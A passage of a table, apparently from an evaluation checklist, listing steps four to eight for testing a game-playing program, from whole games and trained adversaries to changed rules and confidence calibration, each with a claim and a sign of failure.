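| 4. Whole games against varied opponents | Its skills work together in positions it reaches itself | Puzzle scores rise while game results fall |
| 5. A new adversary trained against the finished program, at several search budgets | A failure is expensive to find | An adversary that loses to ordinary players wins repeatedly, even against a large search |
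| 6. Another new adversary after every repair | The repair covers more than the known attack | A variation of the old attack works |
| 7. Changed rules, pieces or board sizes, if the program will meet them | The judgement carries over, as well as the rules | Moves remain legal but are little better than random |
| 8. Confidence recorded in all the other steps | Low confidence identifies most failures | The program is as confident in its failures as in its successes |
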